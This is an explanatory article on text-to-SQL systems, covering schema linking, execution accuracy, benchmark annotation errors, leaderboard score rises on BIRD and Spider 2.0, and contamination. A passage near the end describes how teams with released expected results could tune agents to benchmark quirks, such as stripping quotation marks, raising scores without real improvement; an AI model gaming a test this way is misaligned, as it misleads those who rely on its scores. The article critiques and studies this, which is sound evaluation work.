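# Why AI Models That Query Business Databases Score Differently on Research Benchmarks and on Realistic Business Tests

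## How does a model query a business database, and how is it graded?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Most companies keep their orders, invoices and staff records in such databases, and getting an answer from one normally takes someone who can write SQL. A text-to-SQL system lets a sales manager type the question instead. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) traces the task from hand-written rules and templates, through purpose-built neural networks, to the large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that most systems now use.

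Researchers compare these systems on public test sets called benchmarks, which usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions over many databases. Systems that do well on them have often done much worse on small tests built around one company's data. Part of this gap comes from the task itself and part from how graders mark the answers. An invented question can illustrate both.

### Two tables and an undocumented code

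A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a customer or an order, and each column holds one fact about it. Imagine a wholesaler with a customers table:

| cust_id | cust_name | cust_stat_cd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder Ltd | A |
| 2 | Birch & Co | R |
| 3 | Cedar plc | X |
| 4 | Dogwood Inc | A |

and an orders table:

| order_id | cust_id | order_date | amount |
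|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-07-14 | 400 |
| 102 | 2 | 2026-08-03 | 250 |
| 103 | 3 | 2026-08-20 | 300 |
| 104 | 1 | 2026-09-09 | 150 |
| 105 | 4 | 2026-05-30 | 500 |

The column `cust_id` appears in both tables and links them. In customers it is a primary key, a value that no two rows share. In orders it is a foreign key, which refers to the customer who placed the order. A query that matches the rows of two tables on such a key performs a join. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the connections between them.

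In November 2026 a manager asks, "What did active customers spend last quarter?" The quarter is easy enough, July to September. "Active" is harder, because it depends on `cust_stat_cd`, and nobody has documented the codes in that column. The sales staff happen to know that A marks an account in normal use, R a customer who came back after a lapse, and X a closed account. They also know that the firm counts both A and R as active. An analyst who had picked this up over lunch would write:

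```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.cust_id = c.cust_id
WHERE c.cust_stat_cd IN ('A', 'R')
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND o.order_date <  '2026-10-01';
```

The FROM and JOIN lines combine the tables, the WHERE conditions keep the rows that qualify, and SUM adds up the amounts. In a test, this would be the gold query, which the test's makers treat as the correct answer.

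A model given only the schema and the stored values could easily interpret `A` as active. Its query might then differ from the analyst's in only one line, which would read `WHERE c.cust_stat_cd = 'A'`.

| Query | Status codes it keeps | Orders it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | A and R | 101, 102, 104 | 800 |
| Plausible but wrong | A | 101, 104 | 550 |

The wrong query runs without an error and returns a plausible figure that is 250 too low. The model lacked domain knowledge, the facts and definitions that a query needs but the schema does not state.

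### From the question to the query

Dave and colleagues put the task formally. Given a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system looks for the most probable query:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

The wholesaler's problem is that neither *q* nor *S* includes the meaning of status R. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BIRD benchmark, adds a third input, *K*, for outside knowledge. Adding "active means status A or R" to *K* removes most of the difficulty.

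A system needs the schema before it can write a query. A schema with two tables fits easily into the prompt, the text that a model receives along with its question. A big company's schema may not fit, or may be so long that the relevant part is hard to find, so the system has to search for the tables it needs. *FlexSQL* (2026) tests a system that explores a database as it works, and the databases in one test set it uses have hundreds of tables.

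The model next does schema linking, which means finding the tables, columns and connections that the words of the question refer to. In the manager's question, "customers" refers to the `customers` table, "spend" to `amount` in the orders table, "last quarter" to a range of `order_date` values, and "active" to `cust_stat_cd`. Only "customers" appears in the schema. The model then writes the SQL, and the database runs it.

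*Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) arranges systems by the number and kind of model calls they use to produce an answer. In the simplest systems, the model writes the query in one pass. Others use a fixed pipeline that links the question to the relevant tables and columns, breaks it into parts, writes the query and revises it. At the other end of the range are agents, in which a controller picks each step based on what earlier steps found. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it changes its code, runs it and observes the result until it has a final answer.

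An agent in the wholesaler's database might list the distinct values of `cust_stat_cd` and discover that R exists, but it would still have to guess what R means. Retrying does not solve this. A misspelt column name produces an error message, and a filter on a code that no customer has produces an empty result, so the agent can see that something may be wrong. A result of 550 gives it no such clue. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) compares a single-pass pipeline with an agentic one on BIRD and reports that the agent's extra attempts corrected some failed first tries but spoiled its answers to other questions.

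### Execution accuracy and its two faults

The most direct way to mark a query is to compare its text with the gold query's. This breaks down quickly, because SQL allows many wordings of one request. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, give the question "which males are older than 18". A query may test age first or gender first and return the same people, yet the two texts differ. They therefore also ran the queries and compared what came back, and that comparison has since become the standard measure. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the gold query:

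$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V_n = \hat{V}_n\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *V*ₙ is the result of the gold query for question *n*, and *V̂*ₙ is the result of the model's query. The term in front of the brackets equals 1 when the two results are identical and 0 when they differ.

Graders define "identical" results differently. BIRD's grader compares results as sets of rows, so row order and duplicate rows don't matter. The basic setting in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' toolkit does check row order when the query specifies one. *BADGER* (2026) lists mismatches that an overly literal grader finds in business results, such as a column named `total_revenue` instead of `revenue`, or $1,234,568 instead of $1,234,567.89. Two teams that both report "execution accuracy" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

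A wrong query can return the right result by luck, even when the results are compared carefully. If Birch & Co had placed its August order in June, no returning customer would have bought anything last quarter. The gold query and the A-only query would then both return 550, and the A-only query would earn full marks. It would still return the wrong result for any quarter in which an R customer orders.

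*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in a BIRD question about male patients who underwent testing between 1995 and 1997, had a diagnosis of Behcet disease and did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts matching examination records, while the generated query counts distinct patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's database. Either count could be correct because the question is ambiguous. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without a required DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, because the test database held no duplicates at the time.

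A sound query can also score 0 on execution accuracy. Suppose the model gets the codes right, but its query returns the number of orders (3) as well as the total (800). A manager would accept that answer, but the grader marks it wrong because it has two columns and the reference result has one.

Such column mismatches are common. *DRL* (2026) examines 50 failures and attributes 40 to the model. In 17 of those 40, the largest group, the query returned extra columns or left some out. *DRL* counts these as errors on a strict reading of the question. A more lenient grader would probably accept some of them, because the same output can be wrong or helpful depending on how clearly the question specified the columns.

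Lucky matches push a score up and column mismatches push it down. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

### Attempts at repair

Running both queries on more than one database can catch lucky matches. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) describes a way to choose the databases. The method alters the gold query in one place at a time, for example by changing a number, replacing "at least" with "greater than", or removing a condition. This produced an average of 94 near-misses per gold query. The method then generates random databases and keeps the few that expose the near-misses by returning different results for them than for the gold query. In the wholesaler example, one near-miss would drop R from the list of codes, and any database in which an R customer ordered last quarter would expose it. A single database left 5 percent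 of the near-misses undetected, while a thousand random databases left less than 1 percent undetected. Because the near-misses were artificial, the 5 percent figure does not estimate how often real models get lucky.

Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool searches for a small database on which the two queries return different results, whereas the earlier method samples databases. It translates both queries into logical constraints and passes them to a solver. For example, a single row with an id of 2 is enough to distinguish "id greater than 1" from "id greater than 2". If the solver finds no such database, the queries agree on every database up to the chosen table size, but they may still differ on larger ones.

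Both methods can be too strict. For example, a query might include an unnecessary condition that amounts be zero or more. The condition does no harm if the wholesaler never records a negative amount, but a generated database may well contain one, and the query then fails. Both methods also grade against the gold query, which is sometimes wrong.

Test makers can address the query that returned 800 and 3 by writing several gold queries per question, as *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends. Adding more databases does not help with this problem. The toolkit of Hassanzadeh and colleagues compares a query with each accepted answer and keeps the best score. Their example is a request for "a list of customers", which could correctly return IDs, names or both. The manager's question is also somewhat ambiguous, since a breakdown by customer (Alder 550, Birch 250) answers it too.

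Graders can also relax the comparison. One setting in the toolkit accepts answers with extra or missing columns. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) accepts extra columns but not missing ones, because an experienced user can easily drop a column but must rerun the query to recover a missing one. That rule seems better for business use, where a missing figure is a real failure. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes partial credit instead of pass or fail. Its precision is the share of returned cells that are correct, and its recall is the share of the gold result's cells that the query recovered. The answer 800 and 3 would get a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the answer 550 would get 0 on both.

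When no rule can determine whether a query answers the question, some graders use another language model to judge it. They give this model the question, the query and usually part of the result. *ROSE* (2026) builds such a judge from two opposed roles, a prover and a refuter, and reports that it agrees with experts more closely than any earlier measure in its comparison.

How far to trust a judge depends heavily on which model does the judging. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) checked a judge that a company was already using, built on the small model gpt-4o-mini. They measured its agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 cases drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged, and 0.42 on 200 cases drawn at random.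 About two thirds of the judge's false alarms came from misreading codes in a customer column, the same kind of mistake that a model writing queries can make with `cust_stat_cd`. The judge took the codes E and z for invalid grades and rejected queries for including them, although they were legitimate codes for "other" and "not provided".

Stronger judges did far better. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.94 and 0.93 on the random cases, and 0.72 and 0.71 on the contested ones. *AgentNLQ* (2026) reports over 97 percent agreement with human evaluation for a judge built on GPT-4o. That judge's task was easier because it compared each result with a known correct answer, which the company's judge did not have. Raw agreement also tends to be higher than kappa when most answers are correct.

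### Four public benchmarks

Researchers in this field often use four benchmarks. The column counts and query lengths below come from Lei and colleagues, who compared all four. They measure query length in tokens, which here are pieces of SQL separated by spaces.

| | WikiSQL | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Questions | 80,654 | 10,181 | 12,751 | 632 |
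| Who wrote them | Crowd workers, paraphrasing template questions | 11 computer science students | Crowd workers who had passed an exam, with separate SQL writers | Eight of the benchmark's authors |
| Databases | 24,241 single tables | 200 | 95 | 213 |
| Tables per database | 1 | 5.1 | 7.3 | From 14.4 on average in the SQLite part to hundreds in the Snowflake part |
| Columns per database | 6.3 | 27.1 | 54.2 | 743.5 |
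| Tokens per gold query | 12.2 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 148.3 |

*Seq2SQL* introduced the WikiSQL benchmark. For each example, a program generated a random query over a Wikipedia table and used a template to turn it into a stiffly worded question. One crowd worker reworded the question, and two others checked that the meaning had not changed. Each query uses only one table, so WikiSQL has no joins and could not include the manager's question.

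*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) went beyond WikiSQL's single tables to joins and nested queries, and like WikiSQL it tested systems on databases they had not seen in training. To isolate the problem of composing SQL, it excluded vague questions and questions that needed knowledge from outside the database. It also rewrote abbreviated column names as ordinary words, so that `stu_id` became "student id". The wholesaler's `cust_stat_cd` would have become something like "customer status code", and the manager's question would have been excluded unless someone reworded it to name the codes. The original rules also gave systems the values to fill in, which for the wholesaler would have been A and R. These choices made sense in 2018, when systems still struggled with SQL's grammar, but they removed what makes the wholesaler's question hard.

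BIRD put some of that back. Li and colleagues took about 80 percent of its databases from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and a Prague repository for machine learning research. The average database holds 549,000 rows, compared with 2,000 in Spider. Stored values can be cryptic. In a basketball database, for example, a center is a player whose `pos` is C. When a question depends on such a fact, BIRD states it in a sentence of "evidence", which systems normally receive with the question. BIRD could have included the manager's question, with a note on what A and R mean.

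Two BIRD annotators independently wrote SQL for each question. If their results agreed, one query became the gold query, and if not, experts reviewed the disagreement. This check catches some errors, but it compares results on only one database, so it can miss an error when both annotators make the same wrong assumption. Li and colleagues consider that unlikely when a database holds many values.

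Spider 2.0 uses cloud data warehouses, large databases that gather an organisation's records from many systems for reporting and analysis. Lei and colleagues accepted only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested structure. They collected long queries from tutorials, forums and open-source projects, and rewrote them to reduce contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, which can inflate its score. They then wrote questions to fit the queries. In the full version, an agent works with a project's files and documentation, and some tasks require it to transform data as well as report it. Two reduced versions, Spider 2.0-lite and Spider 2.0-snow, ask for a single SQL query and had 547 questions each at publication. The grading scripts check only the columns that matter for the question, so an extra column, such as an order count, would not make an answer wrong.

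### Tests built for one business

A firm deciding whether to give its sales managers such a tool needs to know whether it will work on the firm's own tables, which none of these benchmarks can show. An in-practice test is a test set, usually small, built from the schema, questions and rules of one business domain to predict performance there. The wholesaler's test might use fifty questions that managers have asked, leave the cryptic `cust_stat_cd` unchanged, and have an analyst who knows about R write the gold queries.

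That last step is the hardest to carry out. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that questions from live users arrive without a gold query. Execution accuracy also requires a database, or a snapshot of one, to run both queries on. Firms that keep many clients' data in separate databases, or that constantly change their schema, may not have one available.

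Liu and colleagues describe a test set of this kind and say that industry teams routinely build such sets because no public benchmark covers their private databases. Their set models a telecom company's customer table, with 604,146 rows and 43 columns. A program generated synthetic rows in place of real customer data, but the schema keeps the awkward features of the original. True and false are stored as text. Data usage is in bytes, so a question about gigabytes requires division. Columns that record customers' interests are more than 80 percent empty, and an empty cell may mean "not interested" or "unknown". The set has 1,482 accepted questions, far more than a firm could easily write by hand, because language models wrote both the questions and the SQL, and other models checked the results.

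Most in-practice tests are much smaller than that, and many use the same execution accuracy as the public benchmarks, so they have both of its faults. In a test of fifty questions, one wrong query that happens to return the right result, or one right query marked wrong for an extra column, changes the score by two percentage points.

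## How far can a high score on a public benchmark be trusted?

When Lei and colleagues introduced Spider 2.0, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 percent of its tasks. They compared this with scores of 91.2 percent on Spider and 73.0 percent on BIRD. The gap suggested that a good score on the older benchmarks was poor evidence of how well a system would perform on a real data warehouse. That contrast was soon out of date, as the best system on their public leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 90.31 percent by 31 May 2026.

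The 21.3, though, is a score on the full Spider 2.0, while the 90.31 is a score on a reduced version with 547 questions that ask for single queries. On that reduced version, o1-preview scored 23.58 using the benchmark's own basic agent, so the rise to explain is from about 24 to 90.

Scores on BIRD have risen more slowly. The two earliest scores below come from the BIRD project's own page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Google Cloud announced the October 2025 score, and The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported the one from June 2026. The latest, from August 2026, comes from *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that trained its own text-to-SQL model.

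| Date | System | BIRD score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.89 |
| July 2024 | Distillery + GPT-4o | 71.83 |
| October 2025 | Gemini, on a track for single models | 76.13 |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.04 |
| August 2026 | Best on the leaderboard | 82 |
| For comparison | Data engineers and database students | 92.96 |

Thinking Machines also reports scores in the mid-80s for two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, apparently on a corrected version of the questions. The same companies have since released newer models, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

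Spider 2.0 has databases with far more columns than BIRD's and much longer queries, yet its top leaderboard score is now higher, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. The two benchmarks also differ in how much of the answer key is public, how often the maintainers have revised it, and how strictly the grader treats extra columns in a model's answer.

### Why Spider 2.0-Snow scores rose so far

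Stronger models and better agents both contributed. The leaderboard allows a rough comparison because several teams ran the same model in different agents. Spider-Agent is the basic agent that comes with the benchmark.

| Model | Score in Spider-Agent | Score in other agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78 | 38.03 (ReFoRCE) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55 | 54.84 (AutoLink), 63.80 (DSR-SQL) |
| o1-preview | 23.58 | 31.26 (ReFoRCE) |
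| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.78 | 38.39 (Chat2DB-Agent), 61.43 (WindAgent) |
| o3 | none listed | 62.89 (ReFoRCE) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none listed | 79.89 (LingXi Agent), 82.63 (Prism Swarm) |

A specialised agent can multiply a model's score. In the DeepSeek-R1 row, the score rises from 10.55 to 63.80. ReFoRCE, from Hao AI Lab, is one of the few agents here with a public description. It compresses the table descriptions so that a large schema fits into the prompt, restricts the answer's format, explores columns step by step, and chooses the result by a vote among several parallel attempts. A pipeline designed for an older benchmark may be useless on a newer one. CHESS, a respectable entry on BIRD, scored 1.28 on Spider 2.0-Snow with GPT-4o.

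The effect of the model is harder to isolate. ReFoRCE's score doubled when its developers replaced o1-preview with o3. But ReFoRCE also scored higher with DeepSeek-V3 than with o1-preview, although DeepSeek-V3 did much worse than o1-preview in Spider-Agent. Something besides the model probably changed between those ReFoRCE entries, either the agent itself or the grading. The o1-preview score of 31.26 is the same figure Hao AI Lab gave when it first announced ReFoRCE, so it may not have been recalculated after later repairs to the grader.

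Teams have also been able to see the answers. In December 2024 the maintainers released the expected results for every question so that teams could score themselves, along with the gold queries for a small share of the questions. Two weeks later they advised against training models on those queries. A team can follow that advice and still run its agent, look at which answers fail, adjust the instructions and try again until the score goes up. No public record shows how often teams did this. The four highest entries name no underlying model and link to no paper, so outsiders can't easily check whether those teams did.

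The benchmark's grading also changed over time. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes some of the benchmark's original makers, reports that each task started with one gold query. As more teams submitted results, the maintainers found that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results, and they kept updating the grader to accept them. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, a May 2026 study by the company Emergence AI, counts 1,544 files of accepted results for the 547 questions, or nearly three per question. Accepting more correct answers makes the grading fairer, but it also raises scores without any system improving.

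Other changes to the environment push scores down. Many of the benchmark's databases are still being updated, while the stored answers come from a fixed moment. Emergence AI examined 32 questions on which its result did not match the stored answer and blamed the benchmark for 28 of them. In 20, the data had changed. One query correctly counted 467 users where the stored answer was 465. Another five failed because the questions were written for Google's BigQuery and do not carry over exactly to Snowflake, and three failed because a data provider had withdrawn access. Emergence AI has an interest in blaming the benchmark, but it lists a cause for each question, and most of the causes are easy to check. If no system can get those 28 right, the highest possible score is about 95 percent.

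The best evidence of real improvement in models comes from new questions. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* rewrote Spider 2.0-Snow tasks so that each query must also call a language model from within SQL, such as to classify customer reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.3 percent of the 465 rewritten tasks in a minimal setup based on Spider-Agent. Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 25.78 percent of the original tasks in Spider-Agent. The two tests are not equally hard, and the rewritten tasks have more explicit instructions, which helps models. But a model could not have solved the new tasks using only published answers to the old ones. Three specialised agents did no better than the minimal one. Some of the gains from such agents on the original leaderboard may therefore be specific to it, or newer models may no longer need the help.

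### Early audits and the problem of ties

A score also depends on whether the gold queries are right. For years, researchers have been finding annotation errors, which are faults in a test item's question, supplied knowledge or gold query.

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, rechecked by hand the queries from two leading systems that had been marked wrong on the Spider benchmark. They found that 25 percent of these queries were correct for one system and 87 percent for the other. A third of the benchmark's reference queries for the same questions were wrong. By their count, one of the systems, which ran on GPT-4, was more reliable than the reference queries.

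They also measured how often a question can produce a tie. Suppose Dogwood's order at the wholesaler had been for 400 instead of 500, which would tie it with Alder's as the largest. If the manager asks who placed the largest order, a query that sorts the orders and keeps only the top row returns one of the two more or less arbitrarily. A model that returns the other, or both, is marked wrong. About 21 percent of the queries in BIRD's development set and 23 percent of those in Spider's were open to ties or closely related ambiguities, and most of these queries kept only the top row in this way. Since July 2023, BIRD has accepted queries that handle such ties either way.

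BIRD's maintainers have also corrected gold queries. In an early clean-up in September 2023, they fixed all the errors they had found in the development set, the public portion that researchers use for their own testing. GPT-4's score rose from 46.35 to 49.15 percent and ChatGPT's from 37.22 to 42.24 percent, with no change to either model.

Many errors remained after that clean-up. In 2024 the company Arcwise reviewed Mini-Dev, a selection of 500 questions from the development set. It reported errors in 161 of the 498 non-duplicate questions, or 32 percent. Another team found errors in 49 percent of BIRD's questions on finance.

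### The audit by Jin and colleagues

The most thorough review so far is by Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They examined the same 498 Mini-Dev questions and the 121 questions with public gold queries in the 20 August 2025 version of Spider 2.0-Snow. They sorted the faults into four types, and one item can have several.

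| Type of fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev items | Spider 2.0-Snow items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold query does not do what the question asks | For a point at latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, the query gives the two numbers in the wrong order | 77 | 37 |
| The gold query misreads the schema or the data | Queries about schools also take in school districts, because they lack a filter on a column called `rtype` | 152 | 44 |
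| The domain knowledge is wrong | A note equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Items with at least one fault | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The `rtype` case resembles the wholesaler's `cust_stat_cd`. BIRD's annotators had marked `rtype` as not useful, but its codes separate schools from districts. Misreadings of the schema or data are the largest group of errors in both benchmarks, which suggests that people writing gold queries for an unfamiliar database have much the same difficulties as models.

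The review had three stages. First, an AI agent running on OpenAI's o3 tested each item's gold query against the database, using up to 30 rounds of small queries, and wrote a report. Two of the researchers then independently checked every item the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They looked up any outside knowledge that a question depended on. Finally, they searched for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database, and for BIRD they added the errors Arcwise had found.

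The researchers upheld 228 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD items and 70 of its 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow items. Nobody reviewed every unflagged item with the same care, so the audit could have missed errors. It caught 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise found, which is reassuring. But Thinking Machines describes a later clean-up of BIRD's training set, by some of the same researchers, in which o3 found only 24.5 percent of the errors that human experts flagged.

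The error count includes ambiguous questions, even those most readers would interpret the same way, and careless gold queries that happen to return the right result on the benchmark's data. An error rate of 52.8 percent therefore does not mean that the grader marks half of all correct answers wrong. The judgments also vary somewhat. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues on the same project, puts the Spider 2.0-Snow error rate at 66.1 percent, which differs from the longer paper's figure by four of the 121 questions.

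### What corrected questions did to the rankings

To find out whether the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected every error they found. They changed 48 items, rewriting the gold query in 41, the question in 19 and the supplied knowledge in 17, and correcting one schema description.

For six items, the researchers also added rows to the database to expose results that matched only by chance. One of these items asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorted lap times as text, which puts 9 minutes after 11 minutes because the character 9 comes after the character 1. No lap in the data was long enough to reveal the mistake, so they invented one of just over 11 minutes.

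They then took the 16 BIRD leaderboard agents that had public code they could get to work, and ran each one on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. The changes ranged from a 7 percent fall to a 31 percent rise, relative to each agent's original score.

| Agent | Original place | Corrected place |
|---|---|---|
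| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

A firm that picked the top-ranked agent on the original questions would have chosen the one that ranked seventh on the corrected questions. On average, agents moved five places between the two rankings.

The researchers compared the agents' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the full set reasonably well. The rankings on the original and corrected versions of those 100 questions correlated at only 0.32. With 16 agents, two unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly about 23 percent of the time.

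On a test of 100 questions, one or two answers can change the order of agents with similar scores, so their exact positions deserve little weight. CHESS's rise from 62 to 81 percent is too large to dismiss in this way. CHESS's answer went from wrong to right in 12 cases where the researchers had changed only the gold query. In 11 of those, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected version. Five of the 12 gold queries had counted duplicates because they left out DISTINCT, and CHESS was marked wrong for including it.

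The score of SFT CodeS-15B, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, instead fell from 56 to 52 percent. On two of the questions where CHESS had lost points for correctly using DISTINCT, this model had wrongly omitted it, as the annotator had, and was marked correct.

### A second check, by researchers at Google

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, a program that judges whether a query answers a question without access to a gold query. One version has a language model invent a tiny database and work out what the answer should be on it, then runs the query on that database and compares the results. This version rejected 1,067 of the gold queries in Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, KaggleDBQA. The researchers had at first assumed that such rejections were the verifier's mistakes.

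The researchers checked 90 of the rejected items by hand and found the benchmark at fault in 63. One question is about acres burned in North Carolina, but its gold query filters for `NY`. Another is about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. Its gold query counts rows instead of distinct cities, which gives the right answer for Orange County but would return 36 instead of 16 for Loudoun County.

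This sample is the basis for the paper's headline claim that over two thirds of apparent system failures stem from flawed labels. The claim is somewhat broader than the evidence, because the 90 items were gold queries that the verifier had rejected, not a sample of failed answers. The result also depended heavily on whether the verifier accepted a second query, which a text-to-SQL system had written for the same question. The benchmark was at fault in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier accepted the system's query, but in only 20 of the 45 where it rejected both queries.

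An estimated 674 of the 1,067 rejected items are faulty, with a 99 percent interval from 359 to 910. About 349 of these are in BIRD, or 23 percent of its development set. That share is a minimum, because nobody checked the gold queries that the verifier had accepted. Jin and colleagues found a much higher rate, 52.8 percent, using a broader definition and examining each item much more closely.

### What faulty items do to a score

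A simple formula connects the error rate to the score:

$$\text{observed score} = a(1-e) + be$$

Here *a* is the system's true accuracy, *e* is the share of faulty items, and *b* is the chance that the system's answer matches the gold result on a faulty item. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, a fifth of the items are faulty, and its answer matches the gold result on one in ten of the faulty items. It gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the sound items and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the faulty ones, so the faulty items lower its score to 74 percent, 16 points below its true accuracy.

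Subtracting *a* from both sides shows that the distortion equals *e*(*b* − *a*). Faulty items lower a score when the system matches their reference answers less often than it answers correctly, and raise it when the system matches them more often.

The re-test can be used to estimate realistic values for *b*. If *e* is 0.48 and the corrected score is taken as true accuracy, *b* is about 0.41 for CHESS and 0.60 for SFT CodeS-15B. Both are far above one in ten, partly because many faults are too mild to change the result. For SFT CodeS-15B, *b* is also higher than the model's accuracy of 0.52, which is why its original score overstated its accuracy. These estimates are rough because the formula treats faulty and sound items as equally hard.

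### How can a system score 90 percent on a faulty test?

If 62.8 percent of Spider 2.0-Snow's items were still faulty, a perfect system would have to match the reference answer on 85 percent of the faulty items to score 90.31. At CHESS's rate of 0.41, it would score about 63. A score of 90.31 therefore implies that fewer items are still faulty, that the system matches faulty answers more often than CHESS did, or both.

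The most innocent explanation is that errors in the benchmark were corrected. The maintainers updated the gold queries on 29 October 2025, ten weeks after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, and the additional accepted results will have allowed many more answers to ambiguous questions to count as correct. Even a perfect system could score 90 only if no more than about one item in six were still faulty, assuming it matched the gold results of faulty items as often as CHESS did. The 121 audited questions may also have been faulty more often than the other 426, whose gold queries were not public.

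Systems may also have adapted to quirks in the gold answers. In seven of the audited Spider 2.0-Snow questions, an answer passed only if the query stripped out quotation marks, although nothing in the question indicated this. A team with the expected results would quickly notice the pattern and could tell its agent to remove quotation marks everywhere, which would raise the score without making the agent better at answering a sales manager's questions.

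A model can pick up such habits from faulty training examples without anyone intending it. Thinking Machines reports errors in 61.1 percent of about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set, and a wrong gold query in 52.1 percent. The team trained the same model once on the original items and once on a cleaned set. Training on the cleaned set improved results by 16 percent on a corrected version of Mini-Dev, 12 percent on a part of Spider 2.0 that uses the SQLite database system, and 14 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow.

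The human score of 92.96 percent on BIRD is puzzling for the same reason. If BIRD's hidden test set had as many faults as Mini-Dev, even people who made no mistakes would have had to match the answer key on 87 percent of the faulty items to reach that score. Either the hidden set is cleaner, or the people who took the test shared the annotators' conventions. This affects Thinking Machines' claim that its model, ReViSQL-K2.6, has passed the human level. The model scored 92.97 percent on corrected Mini-Dev questions, using the most common result among 16 attempts, while the human figure comes from BIRD's original questions. Nobody seems to have published a human score on the corrected set.

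### Contamination

A benchmark may also have been in a model's training data. The classic demonstration is *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 had been trained on Spider, so they wrote a new test called Termite, with 202 questions over ten handmade databases, each similar in size and style to Spider's. They encrypted the files to keep them out of search engines and future training data. Ten people who knew SQL did about equally well on samples from both tests.

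GPT-3.5 did not.

| Difficulty | Spider (%) | Termite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 | 74.0 |
| Medium | 77.2 | 67.1 |
| Hard | 48.8 | 28.3 |
| Extra hard | 30.9 | 31.1 |

Two further experiments tested for memorization. When the researchers hid a quarter of the column names and asked the model to fill them in, it guessed 33 percent correctly for Spider and 13 percent for Termite. They also removed the foreign keys and sample rows, which makes it harder to tell how tables connect. Accuracy on hard questions stayed at about 49 percent for Spider but fell from 28 to 23 percent for Termite, which would be expected if the model had memorized Spider's databases.

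The evidence is good but not conclusive. On medium questions, removing the foreign keys lowered scores slightly more on Spider than on Termite. Results varied widely between databases, and Spider's column names may be easier to guess. In the human comparison, people picked the right query from three options, which is easier than writing it.

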